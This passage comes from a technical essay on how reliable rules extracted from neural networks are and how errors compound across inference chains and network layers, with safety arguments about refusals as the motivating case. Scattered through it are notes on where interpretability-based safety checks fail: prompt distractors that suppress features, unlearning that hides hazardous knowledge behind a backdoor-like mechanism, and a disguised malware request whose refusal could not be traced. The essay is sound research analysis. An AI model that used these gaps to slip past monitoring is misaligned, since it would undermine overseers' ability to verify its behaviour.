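Combining rules by conjunction can take accuracy below the threshold. In 2007, James Hawthorne and Makinson studied which inferences never do this when each rule's accuracy P(B|A) is at least some fixed threshold. Accuracy here again reflects how often a rule has exceptions, rather than how much we doubt it. Their standard is stricter than Adams's test because an inference must work with the rules as they are, and someone with a finished list of 90% rules can't go back and improve them.

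The table shows how low the accuracy of a conclusion can be when each premise is 90% accurate, unless it says otherwise.

| Premises | Conclusion | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| If A then B and C | If A then B | 90% |
| If A then B and C | If A and B then C | 90% |
| If A then C; if B then C; A and B never occur together | If A or B then C | 90% |
| If A then B; if A then C, without exceptions | If A then B and C | 90% |
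| If A then B; if A then C | If A and B then C | 88.9% |
| If A then C; if B then C | If A or B then C | 81.8% |
| If A then B; if A and B then C | If A then C | 81% |
| If A then B; if A then C | If A then B and C | 80% |
| If A then C | If A and B then C | 0% |
| If A then B; if B then C | If A then C | 0% |

The inferences in the first four rows remain valid at every threshold because none of them adds one rule's exceptions to another's on the same inputs. In the third row, for example, the two rules cover separate inputs, so the conclusion's exception rate is an average of theirs. If A and B overlap, the rate can be higher than that average, because the inputs they share count only once toward the total while the exceptions may all lie outside the overlap.

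These four inferences, with two trivial additions, form a system that Hawthorne proposed in 1996. Hawthorne and Makinson conjectured that it yields every inference that has finitely many premises and is safe at all thresholds. Jeff Paris and Richard Simmonds refuted this in 2009. One of their counterexamples involves three features, no two of which ever occur together. If "A₁ or A₂", "A₁ or A₃" and "A₂ or A₃" each lead to C with 90% accuracy, then "A₁ or A₂ or A₃" does too. Adding up the three premises counts every input twice and every exception twice, so the overall exception rate can't exceed 10%. This inference is safe, but Hawthorne's system can't derive it. Paris and Simmonds found an infinite family of such inferences that completes the system. The inference about the Titanic's crew is not among them, because it fails at thresholds below 50%.

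The next four rows, from 88.9% down to 80%, are lossy in Makinson's sense. Their conclusions fall below the threshold, but a conclusion's exception rate never exceeds the sum of its premises' exception rates. An assessor can use them a few times if the original rules are well above the standard the conclusion must meet.

The last two rows have no such limit, so a single step can lose everything, whether someone chose the extra condition innocently or an opponent chose it to do damage. This is why Makinson rejects Johnson and Parikh's argument that adding a condition to a rule is nearly always safe.

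## How accurate are the rules extracted from networks, and on which inputs?

Few rules extracted from neural networks have a reported rule accuracy near 99%, and many have no reported rule accuracy at all. Researchers more often report an F1 score, the rule set's accuracy on the task the network was trained for, or its fidelity to the network. For a rule "if A then B", F1 is the harmonic mean of the rule accuracy, P(B|A), and the accuracy of the reverse rule, P(A|B), so an F1 of 0.90 is compatible with any rule accuracy from 82% to 100%.

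### Older methods

Some early methods produced rules with no exceptions. Thrun's 1990s paper *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* describes a way to prove that a rule holds on every input it covers. The method assigns each unit in the network a range of possible activations and narrows these ranges from layer to layer. The rule is proved if none of the remaining activations would contradict it.

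Thrun extracted rules from a small network that modelled a robot arm mounted on a table. The rules separated safe joint angles from those that would drive the arm into the table. About 11 rules covered half of all possible positions, but 10,000 rules covered only 84.4%. The rules became narrower as the tip of the arm came closer to the table, so most of the gaps were probably near the table. A safety argument based on these rules would be sound, but its coverage would be weakest where the arm is closest to a collision.

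Thrun also warned that approximate methods can accumulate errors in deep networks. In *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) compared their own method, ECLAIRE, with two methods that rewrite rules one layer at a time. ECLAIRE links each hidden layer directly to the network's answer, then replaces the conditions on that layer with conditions on the input. On a simple logical task, its rules had 91.4% fidelity, compared with about 88% for the layer-by-layer rules.

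The difference was much larger for a network that recognised the 26 letters of the alphabet with 95% accuracy. The layer-by-layer rules agreed with it about 4% of the time, which is no better than guessing, while ECLAIRE's rules agreed 55.7% of the time. A simpler method that imitated the network's answers without using its internals reached 60.3%. Accumulated error may not fully explain the layer-by-layer result, because those methods had to discard a lot of detail to finish within six hours.

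ECLAIRE's highest fidelity was 94.7%, on a breast cancer task. On a second breast cancer task its fidelity was 89.4%, but its rules were less accurate than always choosing the most common class. The rules were right on 88.9% of samples, and 91.3% of samples belonged to that class.

### Accuracy on a task is not fidelity

*Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from larger image classifiers. Its method, NeuroLogic, finds the neurons that contribute most to recognising a class and sets a threshold for each. It then records which combinations of active neurons occur in the training images of that class, and each combination becomes the "if" part of a rule. For a four-layer network that reads handwritten digits, NeuroLogic found about 1,640 combinations per digit. The rules classified 89.4% of new images correctly, compared with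 97.6% for the network.

These figures compare the rules with the correct labels, but a claim about the network depends on fidelity, which is how often the rules agree with the network. The Fréchet bounds put fidelity on the digits between 87.0% and 91.7%, because the rules and the network must both be right on at least 87.0% of the digits, and exactly one of them must be right on at least 8.3%. For ResNet50, a much larger network that classifies photographs, the rules were 71.3% accurate and the network 76.1%. The accuracy gap is smaller, but fidelity could be anywhere from 47% to 95%, because the rules and the network both make many mistakes and may make them on different images.

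Geng and colleagues also tested a short chain of rules, from pixels to neurons to digits, by replacing each condition on a neuron in the digit network with a condition on the pixels. The extra link lowered accuracy by about six percentage points or more, to 83.4%.

Their figures for single rules measure how often images of a class meet the rule's conditions, but a chain depends on how often images that meet the conditions belong to the class. For example, the rule "if the image shows a nose, ears and legs, it is an English springer" (a breed of dog) fits all 892 springer images, but other breeds also have these parts.

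### Rules for attention features

Attention layers let a language model use earlier words when it processes the current one. Friedman and colleagues extracted rules for features in the attention layers of GPT-2 small, such as "if the current word is 'then' and 'If' came earlier, the feature is active". They derived the rules from the network's weights, then tested how well the rules predicted whether a feature was active. About 100 rules described most features well. The rules worked better in early layers than in later ones.

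The test was much easier than ordinary text would be. For each feature, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 passages that activated it most and 100 random passages that didn't activate it at all, then used half for testing. Suppose a set of rules matches 95% of the active passages and wrongly matches 5% of the inactive ones. In the test, where half the passages are active, 95% of matches are correct. But if the feature is active on one token in 1,000, only about 2% of matches in ordinary text are correct, because the rules also match 5% of the far more numerous inactive tokens. The test also leaves out weak activations, which are probably harder to predict.

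Some exceptions come from suppression, as in the Montreal example. Between 5% and 25% of the passages that fit a rule also contain a "distractor", a word that draws attention away from the relevant one and weakens the feature. For example, one feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://", but the word "twitter" suppresses it. When Friedman and colleagues added copies of a distractor to the start of passages, the feature's activation fell further with each copy. Anyone who can write the prompt can therefore produce these exceptions on purpose.

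### Which links can carry an inference?

A link between two features can mean that they are often active on the same inputs (co-occurrence), that one is active on most inputs where the other is (implication), or that changing one changes the other (causal effect). Links can be chained only if they are implications with a known direction and accuracy.

Winnicki and colleagues used a biology textbook to build a co-occurrence graph of features from Google's model Gemma 2. They measured the strength of each link with the Jaccard index, the number of sentences with both features divided by the number with at least one. They judged the graph by whether it grouped features by chapter and subchapter. It did, but their results don't show how well one feature predicts another.

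The Jaccard index is the same for "if A then B" and "if B then A", and it can be very low even when one of these rules is accurate. In the running example, 990 prompts have both the rare chemical (A) and a dangerous request (B), and 100,010 have at least one of them, so the index is about 1%, although "if A then B" is 99% accurate. A graph that keeps only each feature's strongest neighbours would probably leave out the link between A and B.

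Rules with a high Jaccard index are safer to chain than rules with high accuracy. One minus the index behaves like a distance, so its value between the two ends of a chain is at most the sum of its values over the steps. If A and B have an index of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C have an index of at least 0.8, and P(C|A) is also at least 80%. The base-rate ratio causes no trouble because two features can have a high index only if they are about equally common. But this also rules out chains from a rare feature to a common one, which the running example needs.

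In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied implication between features using formal concept analysis, which orders sets by which ones contain which. They applied it to 36 sparse autoencoders for the smallest Gemma 2 model and about 169,000 tokens. They linked each feature to the smallest one that covered at least 70% of its tokens, rather than requiring exact containment, which would give rules with no exceptions. Chaining two such links guarantees only 40% accuracy even if the first two features are equally common, and guarantees nothing if the middle feature is more than about 2.3 times as common as the first.

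In 87% of the links, the covering feature was broad, meaning it was active on at least 1% of all tokens. When it was rarer, 70% of the pairs made sense as a specific concept and a general one, such as CNN and news media.

A rule that one activation implies another also need not reflect a relation between their meanings. Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial clusters of points that partly overlapped but had no hierarchy. The learned region for an inner cluster still covered 92–95% of the neighbouring cluster further out, while the outer cluster's region covered 70–73% of the inner one. A rule drawn from this pattern would correctly predict activations on similar data, but it would not show that one category was part of the other.

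Liu and Deng (2026) tested the causal effects of features in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* They used the weights of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 to calculate which output tokens each feature should promote, then looked for features that promote a coherent group, such as different forms of "trust". About a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models qualified, though the share depends on the cut-offs. They then removed qualifying features from Llama and the larger Gemma model, each on the prompt that activated it most, and measured the change in the score of its top token. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, the change was larger for the qualifying feature than for a comparable non-qualifying one. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with at most 0.13 for the non-qualifying features. A change of 0.8 changes a token's odds by a factor of about 2.2 if the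 other scores stay the same.

This is good evidence that these features affect the output, but it doesn't show how often the token appears when the feature is active. A feature can raise a token's odds on every prompt and still rarely change which token the model produces. The results also come from the prompts where each feature is strongest.

| Source | What a link means | Use in a chain |
|---|---|---|
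| Balcells and colleagues | Share of tokens with one feature that also have the other | Gives rule accuracy, but base rates are needed too |
| Winnicki and colleagues, textbook graph | Co-occurrence in sentences | Safe only if the Jaccard index is high |
| Winnicki and colleagues, passage graph | A pathway between features that are active in a chosen passage | Helps explain that passage, but gives no exception rate |
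| Zhang and colleagues | One feature covers at least 70% of another's tokens | Too weak for more than a step or two |
| Liu and Deng | Removing a feature changes a token's score | Supports a claim about causes, but gives no exception rate |

### Feature absorption

David Chanin and several co-authors described feature absorption in 2024, using spelling as the test case. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a feature for tokens that begin with "s" and another for the token "short". Both should be active on "short", but training penalises activating many features at once. The autoencoder can reduce this penalty by adding the "begins with s" direction to the "short" feature. The general feature then stays inactive on "short", although it still activates on most other words that begin with "s".

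A rule that holds for words by definition, such as "if the word is 'short', it begins with s", can fail almost every time as a rule about the matching features. Every token that begins with "tw" also begins with "t". For each prefix of this kind, Zhang and colleagues found the smallest feature that was active on at least 70% of the prefix's tokens. They compared 58,104 pairs of prefixes, and the longer prefix's feature was nested inside the shorter prefix's feature in only 0.8% of them. In 39% of pairs, both prefixes had the same feature.

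Absorption makes exceptions cluster. In one autoencoder with about 4,000 features, the feature for "s" missed 682 tokens that begin with "s", and 306 of these (45%) activated a feature for the fragment "st" instead. Elsewhere the clusters were smaller and more numerous, with features for single words or stems each accounting for about 1% of the general feature's misses and together for 50–71%. The absorbing features rarely matched the exceptions exactly, since about half of the tokens that activated them did not begin with the letter.

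How often absorption occurs depends on the autoencoder, even when the language model is the same. As the number of features active at once increased across autoencoders trained on one model, the accuracy of the rule from a specific feature to a general one rose from 41% to 91% and then 99%. The rise to 99% was only partly an improvement, because the general feature had also become active on unrelated tokens, which raises the base-rate ratio for the next rule.

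Many autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero. Zhang and colleagues found that in these autoencoders the missing general feature had usually been active before this step but too weak to be kept. Researchers could probably avoid many of these exceptions by recording activity before this step, but many more features would then be active on every token.

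In the running example, a feature for the rare chemical might absorb the feature for dangerous requests. The model could still refuse, because the chemical feature's direction would include the direction for danger. But B would be inactive on requests for the chemical, so the rule "if A then B" would fail, and the measured accuracy of "if B then C" would not cover those requests. A researcher who checked P(B|A) would notice the problem, but one who assumed that B was active because such requests are dangerous by definition would miss it.

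### Do the rules hold on unusual inputs?

Researchers usually test rules on ordinary text, and a rule that passes on new samples of the same text may still fail on other inputs. One of Zhang and colleagues' autoencoders had a feature that roughly matched tokens beginning with "b", but it was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". A rule describing the feature's tokens scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary. At that F1, the rule's accuracy could be as low as 38%.

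Suppose the inputs change, but no input's share of the inputs where A holds grows by more than a factor of k. Then the exception rate of the rule "if A then B" also grows by at most a factor of k. If k is 10, a rule with 1% exceptions on the original text would have at most 10% on the new inputs. The bound is useless when the new inputs include kinds that were absent from the original text, because k is then infinite.

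In 2023, Dan Friedman and colleagues trained small language models on computer code and on strings of nested brackets. They then simplified the models' internal activations, for example by keeping only a few directions or by replacing similar activations with their average. The simplified models closely matched the originals on data similar to the training data, but matched them less well on data that differed systematically, such as brackets nested more deeply than in training.

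On the new data, the original model sometimes succeeded where the simplified one failed, and in other cases the simplified model did better. The second kind of error is more dangerous for a safety argument, because the simplified model would predict correct behaviour on inputs where the original fails.

Later work found a similar gap for sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in prompts. Classifiers that used a few autoencoder features did well on test prompts similar to the training prompts but clearly worse on other kinds. A simple classifier that used the full activations remained nearly perfect on both, so the network contained information about unfamiliar prompts that the few features had lost. A rule such as "if these features are active, the request is harmful" would therefore have seemed more accurate in tests on familiar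 prompts than it would be on unfamiliar ones.

### Estimating very rare outputs

If exceptions are too rare to appear in a sample, researchers can try to estimate their frequency in other ways. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center tested such methods on small language models with one to four layers. They chose output tokens that the models produced for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and used about four billion samples to measure the true rates. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually find no cases.

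One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for how unusual those inputs are. Another fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to extreme scores. Both worked better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling worked best.

In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each prompt in a sample, then measured how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of prompts. By extrapolating this growth, they could forecast the risk at up to about a thousand times as many prompts, including the risk that a model would help with dangerous chemical synthesis.

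These methods could improve on the 3/N rule for samples without exceptions, but they still need a specified distribution of inputs. Extrapolation also assumes that the extreme cases continue a trend visible in the sample. If a model refuses every dangerous request except those for one unsampled chemical, there may be no trend to extrapolate. A search can find such exceptions, but if it covers the wrong inputs, the estimated exception rate will be too low.

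### Would neurons make better rules?

Using features from a trained dictionary introduces exceptions into the rules, as absorption shows. Rules about the network's own neurons would avoid these exceptions, but researchers long thought that most neurons were too hard to describe. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, and only 5,203 (1.7%) explained more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity.

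Several studies in 2026 were more favourable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. In an essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function if we count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active 7.8% of neurons in selected parts of a Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%.

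Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to two unrelated topics but contributes the same word in both. This helps reconcile their results with *NeuronScope* (2026), which stresses that many neurons are active on several distinct patterns of text. Shone and Dunlap count how often a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time, so both results can be true.

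An active neuron is better evidence about the output it promotes than about the input that activated it. "If this neuron is active, it promotes 'John'" is a better rule than "if this neuron is active, the text is about the Bible", which is a poor one. A chain that starts from the Bible and passes through the neuron to the output "John" doesn't need the poor rule. However, the accuracy of the chain's second rule is an average over prompts about passwords and prompts about the Gospels, so its exceptions could cluster on the Gospels. The neuron is also active more often than a feature for either topic alone would be, which raises the base-rate ratio.

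A neuron with one main function can also have others. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that is occasionally active for tornadoes instead, so its exceptions also cluster around a topic. If 90% of neurons have one main function, a chain of five randomly chosen neurons has a 41% chance of including at least one that doesn't, assuming independence. Researchers can examine the neurons in a particular chain, but they can't examine millions in a graph by hand.

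Larger models may need longer or more complicated rules. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to limit the rise in error to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A rule that mentions only a few of these neurons leaves out more of the computation in a large model than in a small one.

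The choice of text also matters for neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies to Cammarata and Tigges that people wanted interpretability partly to anticipate how models behave in unexpected situations. A neuron that does one thing on ordinary text may do another on text nobody sampled, and the sparsity results don't rule this out.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A "dangerous request" feature made from neurons would therefore probably miss more dangerous requests than a trained classifier, although it would need no labelled data.

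Neurons were more useful for explaining why a rule held. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. On the benchmark, the models appeared to follow the rule "if the question is about hazardous knowledge, the model doesn't know the answer". Shone and Dunlap's analysis of the neurons indicated that most of the unlearning methods had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, by a mechanism similar to a backdoor. The rule could therefore fail on any input that doesn't trigger that mechanism, even if it was accurate on the benchmark.

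## Do errors grow or die out as they pass through a network's layers?

A rule's accuracy describes only one step in the chain. When a layer receives a slightly wrong input, it may magnify the error, pass it on unchanged or remove it, so ten small errors can add up to a large one or to nothing. Researchers study this by replacing parts of a network with simpler descriptions and measuring how far the result differs from the original. The errors can grow enormously in the worst case. The actual error was far smaller in small networks where researchers could measure it, but they could not give a short explanation for the difference.

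### Proofs about networks that find the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest experiment, reported in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks learned to give larger numbers more attention, multiplying it by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then to copy the number that received the most.

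There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can check them all and find the true average accuracy, 99.92%. Checking every input becomes infeasible for larger networks, but an explanation of how the network works should allow a proof that needs less computation. For example, one proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, because correct answers on these guarantee correct answers on the others. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof because the computation it needs grows with the cube of how many different numbers the network can take as input. They also built proofs that need even less computation.

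| Proof | Approximate operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Cheaper, allowing for numbers that two parts share | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Cheaper, treating the parts separately | 2 million | 34.9% |

All four rows describe the same networks. The cubic proof gives an upper bound of 4.7% on their error rate, nearly 60 times the true rate, and the last proof gives a bound of 65%.

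### Why the proofs lose so much

An explanation never covers everything in a network, so Gross and colleagues assume the unexplained part takes whatever values would hurt accuracy most. A proof has to assume the worst case because any milder assumption could be false.

Some of the loss comes from counting combinations that can't occur. Suppose two parts of a network depend on the same input number y, from 0 to 10. One part adds y to a score and the other subtracts it, so they cancel. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately sets y to 0 in the first and 10 in the second, and so allows the score to fall by 10, even though y can't have both values at once. The 70.2% proof avoids much of this loss by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other before taking the worst cases.

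The rest of the loss comes from remainders that multiply. The networks compute their attention scores from a product of four matrices. In one network, Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix, leaving remainders that looked like noise. They then calculated how much the four remainders together could change the difference between two numbers' scores.

| Method | Limit on the change |
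|---|---|
| Multiply the four remainders and read off the largest change | 1.85 |
| Multiply them, then apply a general bound to the product | 10.7 |
| Find the most that each remainder can stretch any input, then multiply these factors | 43 |
| Follow the largest differences through one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Measure the overall size of each remainder's entries, then multiply the sizes | 2,732 |

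On this scale, a number's score typically rises by about 7 when the number goes up by 1. The actual change is at most 1.85, so it is too small to reverse the order of two numbers. With a limit of 43, a proof can't rule out that a number gets more attention than one six higher. The limit of 2,732 is useless, since the scores of 0 and 63 differ by only about 440.

The first method gives the right answer, but it requires the computationally intensive multiplication that a compact proof is meant to avoid. The methods that need less computation must allow for each matrix stretching the previous remainder in the most harmful direction. When Gross and colleagues filled the four remainders with random values, the largest change was typically about 1.31. The real remainders also mostly cancelled, though less well than the random ones. Assuming random errors would therefore have somewhat underestimated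 the real error here, while the guaranteed limits overestimated it by a factor of up to 1,500.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest that future work could settle for estimates of the typical case instead of guarantees. These estimates would be much tighter, but a safety argument that used them would rest on an assumption about how errors combine, as do arguments that assume the rules are independent.

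Better explanations also help. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers small networks that learned to combine reorderings of a few objects. Its new explanation led to proofs that needed less computation and gave tighter bounds than those based on earlier explanations of the same networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies a block of neurons in a network that does clock arithmetic, and aims for proofs whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights, which is the slowest growth possible for a proof that reads every weight.

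### A formula for growth

For networks with many layers, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a proof based on a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one dictionary for several layers. The limit on the error follows a simple pattern:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from this layer.

K is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify any change in its input. The new error arises partly because several features can act on the same neuron, and their effects don't simply add.

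Suppose ten layers each add a new error of 0.01. If K is 1, the limit after ten layers is 0.1, the sum of the errors. If K is 2, the limit is about 10, and if K is one half, it never exceeds 0.02, however many layers there are. The limit therefore depends mostly on K, which measures how much a layer can stretch an error in the worst direction. Real errors may lie in directions that the layer shrinks. So the formula can show that errors stay small when K is below 1, but it can't show that they grow when K is above 1.

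### When the errors of simplified models add up

Researchers often simplify a network in stages. They replace one part with a simpler causal model, check that little has changed, then simplify the next part. A causal model predicts what happens when someone sets a variable by hand, as well as what happens when nobody interferes. Whether the total error is at most the sum of the errors at each stage depends on how researchers measure error.

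In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) simplify a model of how two air conditioners affect a room's temperature. They first delete the influence of one air conditioner, then that of the other. They calculate error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how one probability distribution differs from another. With both air conditioners on their highest setting, the two stages have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the total error is 1.52, more than their sum of 0.61. The original model predicts a temperature above the minimum 39% of the time, and the final model hardly ever does. Rischel and Weichwald show that the error of each stage can be as small as we like while the total is as large as we like.

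They prove that errors do add if the measure meets two conditions:

- The distance from the first model to the third is at most the distance from the first to the second plus the distance from the second to the third.
- Feeding two distributions through the same further mechanism never moves them further apart.

Their own measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which reflects how easily someone could tell from a sample which of two models produced it. By this measure, the two stages have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, which add up to 0.42, but the error across both stages is only 0.37. An even simpler measure that meets both conditions is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. If each of ten simplifications changes no probability by more than one percentage point, all ten together change none by more than ten points.

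Rischel and Weichwald's result looks much better than the n-step bound for chains of rules, where common middle features can multiply the error. Base rates disappear because their measure takes the largest error over all possible interventions, so a model that is wrong only when a rare feature A is active still counts as a bad model. But the researcher must then test the model with A active at every stage. Setting A by hand makes this possible without the rare prompts that activate it, provided that the artificial state resembles a natural one.

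The comparison also has to cover the whole model. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) proves that a simplified model can have no error from A to B and none from B to C, but have an error from A to C. For example, in a small invented network, feature A is active on half of all inputs, B always copies A, and C is active when exactly one of A and B is active. Without intervention, C is never active. If researchers switch B on or off by hand, C is active on half of all inputs either way.

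Suppose a simplified model has B copying A and C active at random half the time. It predicts B correctly when researchers set A, and it predicts C correctly when they set B. But when they set A, it predicts that C will be active half the time, when in fact C is never active. Both links pass their tests because the direct effect of A on C looks like random noise when researchers change only B. Rischel and Weichwald's measure would detect the error because it also covers the effect of setting A on C.

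### Replacing many layers at once

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried simplification on a much larger scale. They replaced every block of neurons in an 18-layer language model with features from a cross-layer transcoder, but left the model's attention unchanged. Each feature in this kind of transcoder can contribute to its own layer and all later ones.

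With 10 million features, the transcoder reproduced the neurons' output with an average error of about 11.5%. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the model with all 17 blocks replaced, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original was more than 80% confident, so the remaining ones were harder than average. Small errors in each block could produce this match rate. If each block independently changed the answer on 4% of prompts, 17 blocks would leave about half the answers unchanged.

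The errors can build up because each block's transcoder receives the output of the earlier substitutes. It was trained on the original model's activations, so these slightly wrong inputs differ from its training data.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the features miss as uninterpretable error nodes and fix the model's attention at its original values. The corrected model matches the original exactly, but only on that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. The match is therefore no evidence that the explanation is right. Ameisen and colleagues then use the corrected model to draw an attribution graph, which shows how features influence one another and the output on that prompt.

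Two scores measure how much of the graph consists of error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which applies them to whole conversations, defines them clearly:

- Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or input tokens rather than error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
- Replacement is the share of the influence from input to output that travels only through features.

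Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoder with an older kind whose features contribute only to their own layer.

| Transcoder | Completeness | Average path length | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 2.3 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 3.7 | 0.37 |

Completeness is nearly the same in both rows, but replacement is much lower where paths are longer. Compounding the loss at each step roughly accounts for this, since 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40. Even with a completeness of 0.95, a ten-step path would keep only about 60% of the influence free of error nodes. Shortening paths therefore helps as much as improving features. But when a feature skips several layers, the graph may omit steps that the network takes.

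Later transcoders for other models have scored higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and for a Llama model with a billion parameters. These scores measure influence on particular prompts, so a replacement score of 0.8 doesn't mean that an explanation holds on 80% of inputs.

The diagrams that people read leave out much more. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues cut the graph to 236 nodes with a completeness of 0.87, or to 27 nodes with a completeness of 0.58. They then picked out the interesting parts by hand and did not score the result. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) gives a stricter version of both scores, in which only features in a labelled group count as explained.

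An average score also hides the prompts where the method fails, which can include the unusual ones that a safety argument most needs to explain. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, disguising the request with misspellings and odd capital letters. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

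Ameisen and colleagues measured how errors grow from layer to layer by making the same small change in the original model and in the corrected substitute, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Over further layers the directions slowly became less similar, and the sizes came to differ drastically. Larger dictionaries made the mismatch in size worse. The researchers suspect one cause is that the substitute keeps certain scaling factors fixed, whereas the original model adjusts them. The growing error is in the explanation, and the original model might handle the same change without trouble.

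### What a test of the middle step proves

The best-known example of a path in an attribution graph is the chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence about the second half of the chain, that the later layers look up the capital of whatever state the middle features represent, since nothing else would have led the model to answer Sacramento.

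The same experiment doesn't test the first half, whether Dallas activates Texas, because the researchers set the middle features themselves. To test that, they would have to change the Dallas features and watch the Texas features. The experiment also doesn't show that the model needs the middle step. The blog post *claude thoughts* notes that the graph includes a shortcut from the Dallas features directly to the features for answering "Austin". A strong enough push towards California can outweigh this shortcut, so the result doesn't show how much the shortcut normally contributes.

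The strength of an intervention generally matters. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its normal value, rather than to zero, before the output changed. When they switched on an inactive feature, they often made it much more active than it usually is. They also tended to choose the range of layers where a change had the greatest effect. These choices are reasonable for testing whether a mechanism exists, but they make it harder to tell how much the mechanism contributes on ordinary inputs, where features have ordinary strengths.

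Some of these tests are also almost certain to succeed. With attention fixed, the graph's direct links follow from simple arithmetic on the weights, so if feature A has a positive direct link to B, suppressing A will nearly always weaken B. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the real test is what happens next, such as whether weakening B also weakens C. For a safety argument, an experiment on a two-link chain therefore mainly provides evidence about the second link.

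Holding attention fixed also leaves out any effect that works by changing which tokens the model attends to. On a multiple-choice question, the graph showed that the model copied the letter B but not how it had identified B as the correct answer. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, extended the method to attention a few months later.

A drop in the output could also just mean that the change damaged the network. To check for this, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* compares the effect of each change with the effect of changing random, unrelated features, using the same number in each layer. If suppressing random features weakens "Austin" just as much, the drop from suppressing the Texas features is weak evidence that those features in particular matter.

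Averaged over 20 prompts, the influence that a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. A graph is therefore a good guide to which links to test, but neither a graph nor an intervention on a single prompt gives an exception rate.

### How a network can remove errors

Errors can grow with depth, but they don't have to. If each gate, or basic part, of a circuit gives the wrong output 1% of the time, a signal that passes through 100 gates in a row will be wrong about 43% of the time, which is little better than a coin toss. But in the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts.

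Von Neumann's solution was to keep several copies of each signal and let them vote. If three copies are each wrong with probability p, independently of each other, and the voting gate itself fails with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

When ε is 1%, copies that are wrong 20% of the time produce a result that is wrong about 11% of the time. Combining three independent results of that kind lowers the error rate to 4.4%, and further rounds lower it to 1.6% and then close to 1%, where it stays. The circuit can then be any depth without the error growing, but it needs many extra gates.

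Voting among three copies helps only if gates fail less than one time in six. In 1991, Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller proved that no design with three-input gates can tolerate a higher failure rate if each gate sends its output to only one other gate. Under the same restriction, William Evans and Nicholas Pippenger found a limit of about 8.9% for a common kind of two-input gate.

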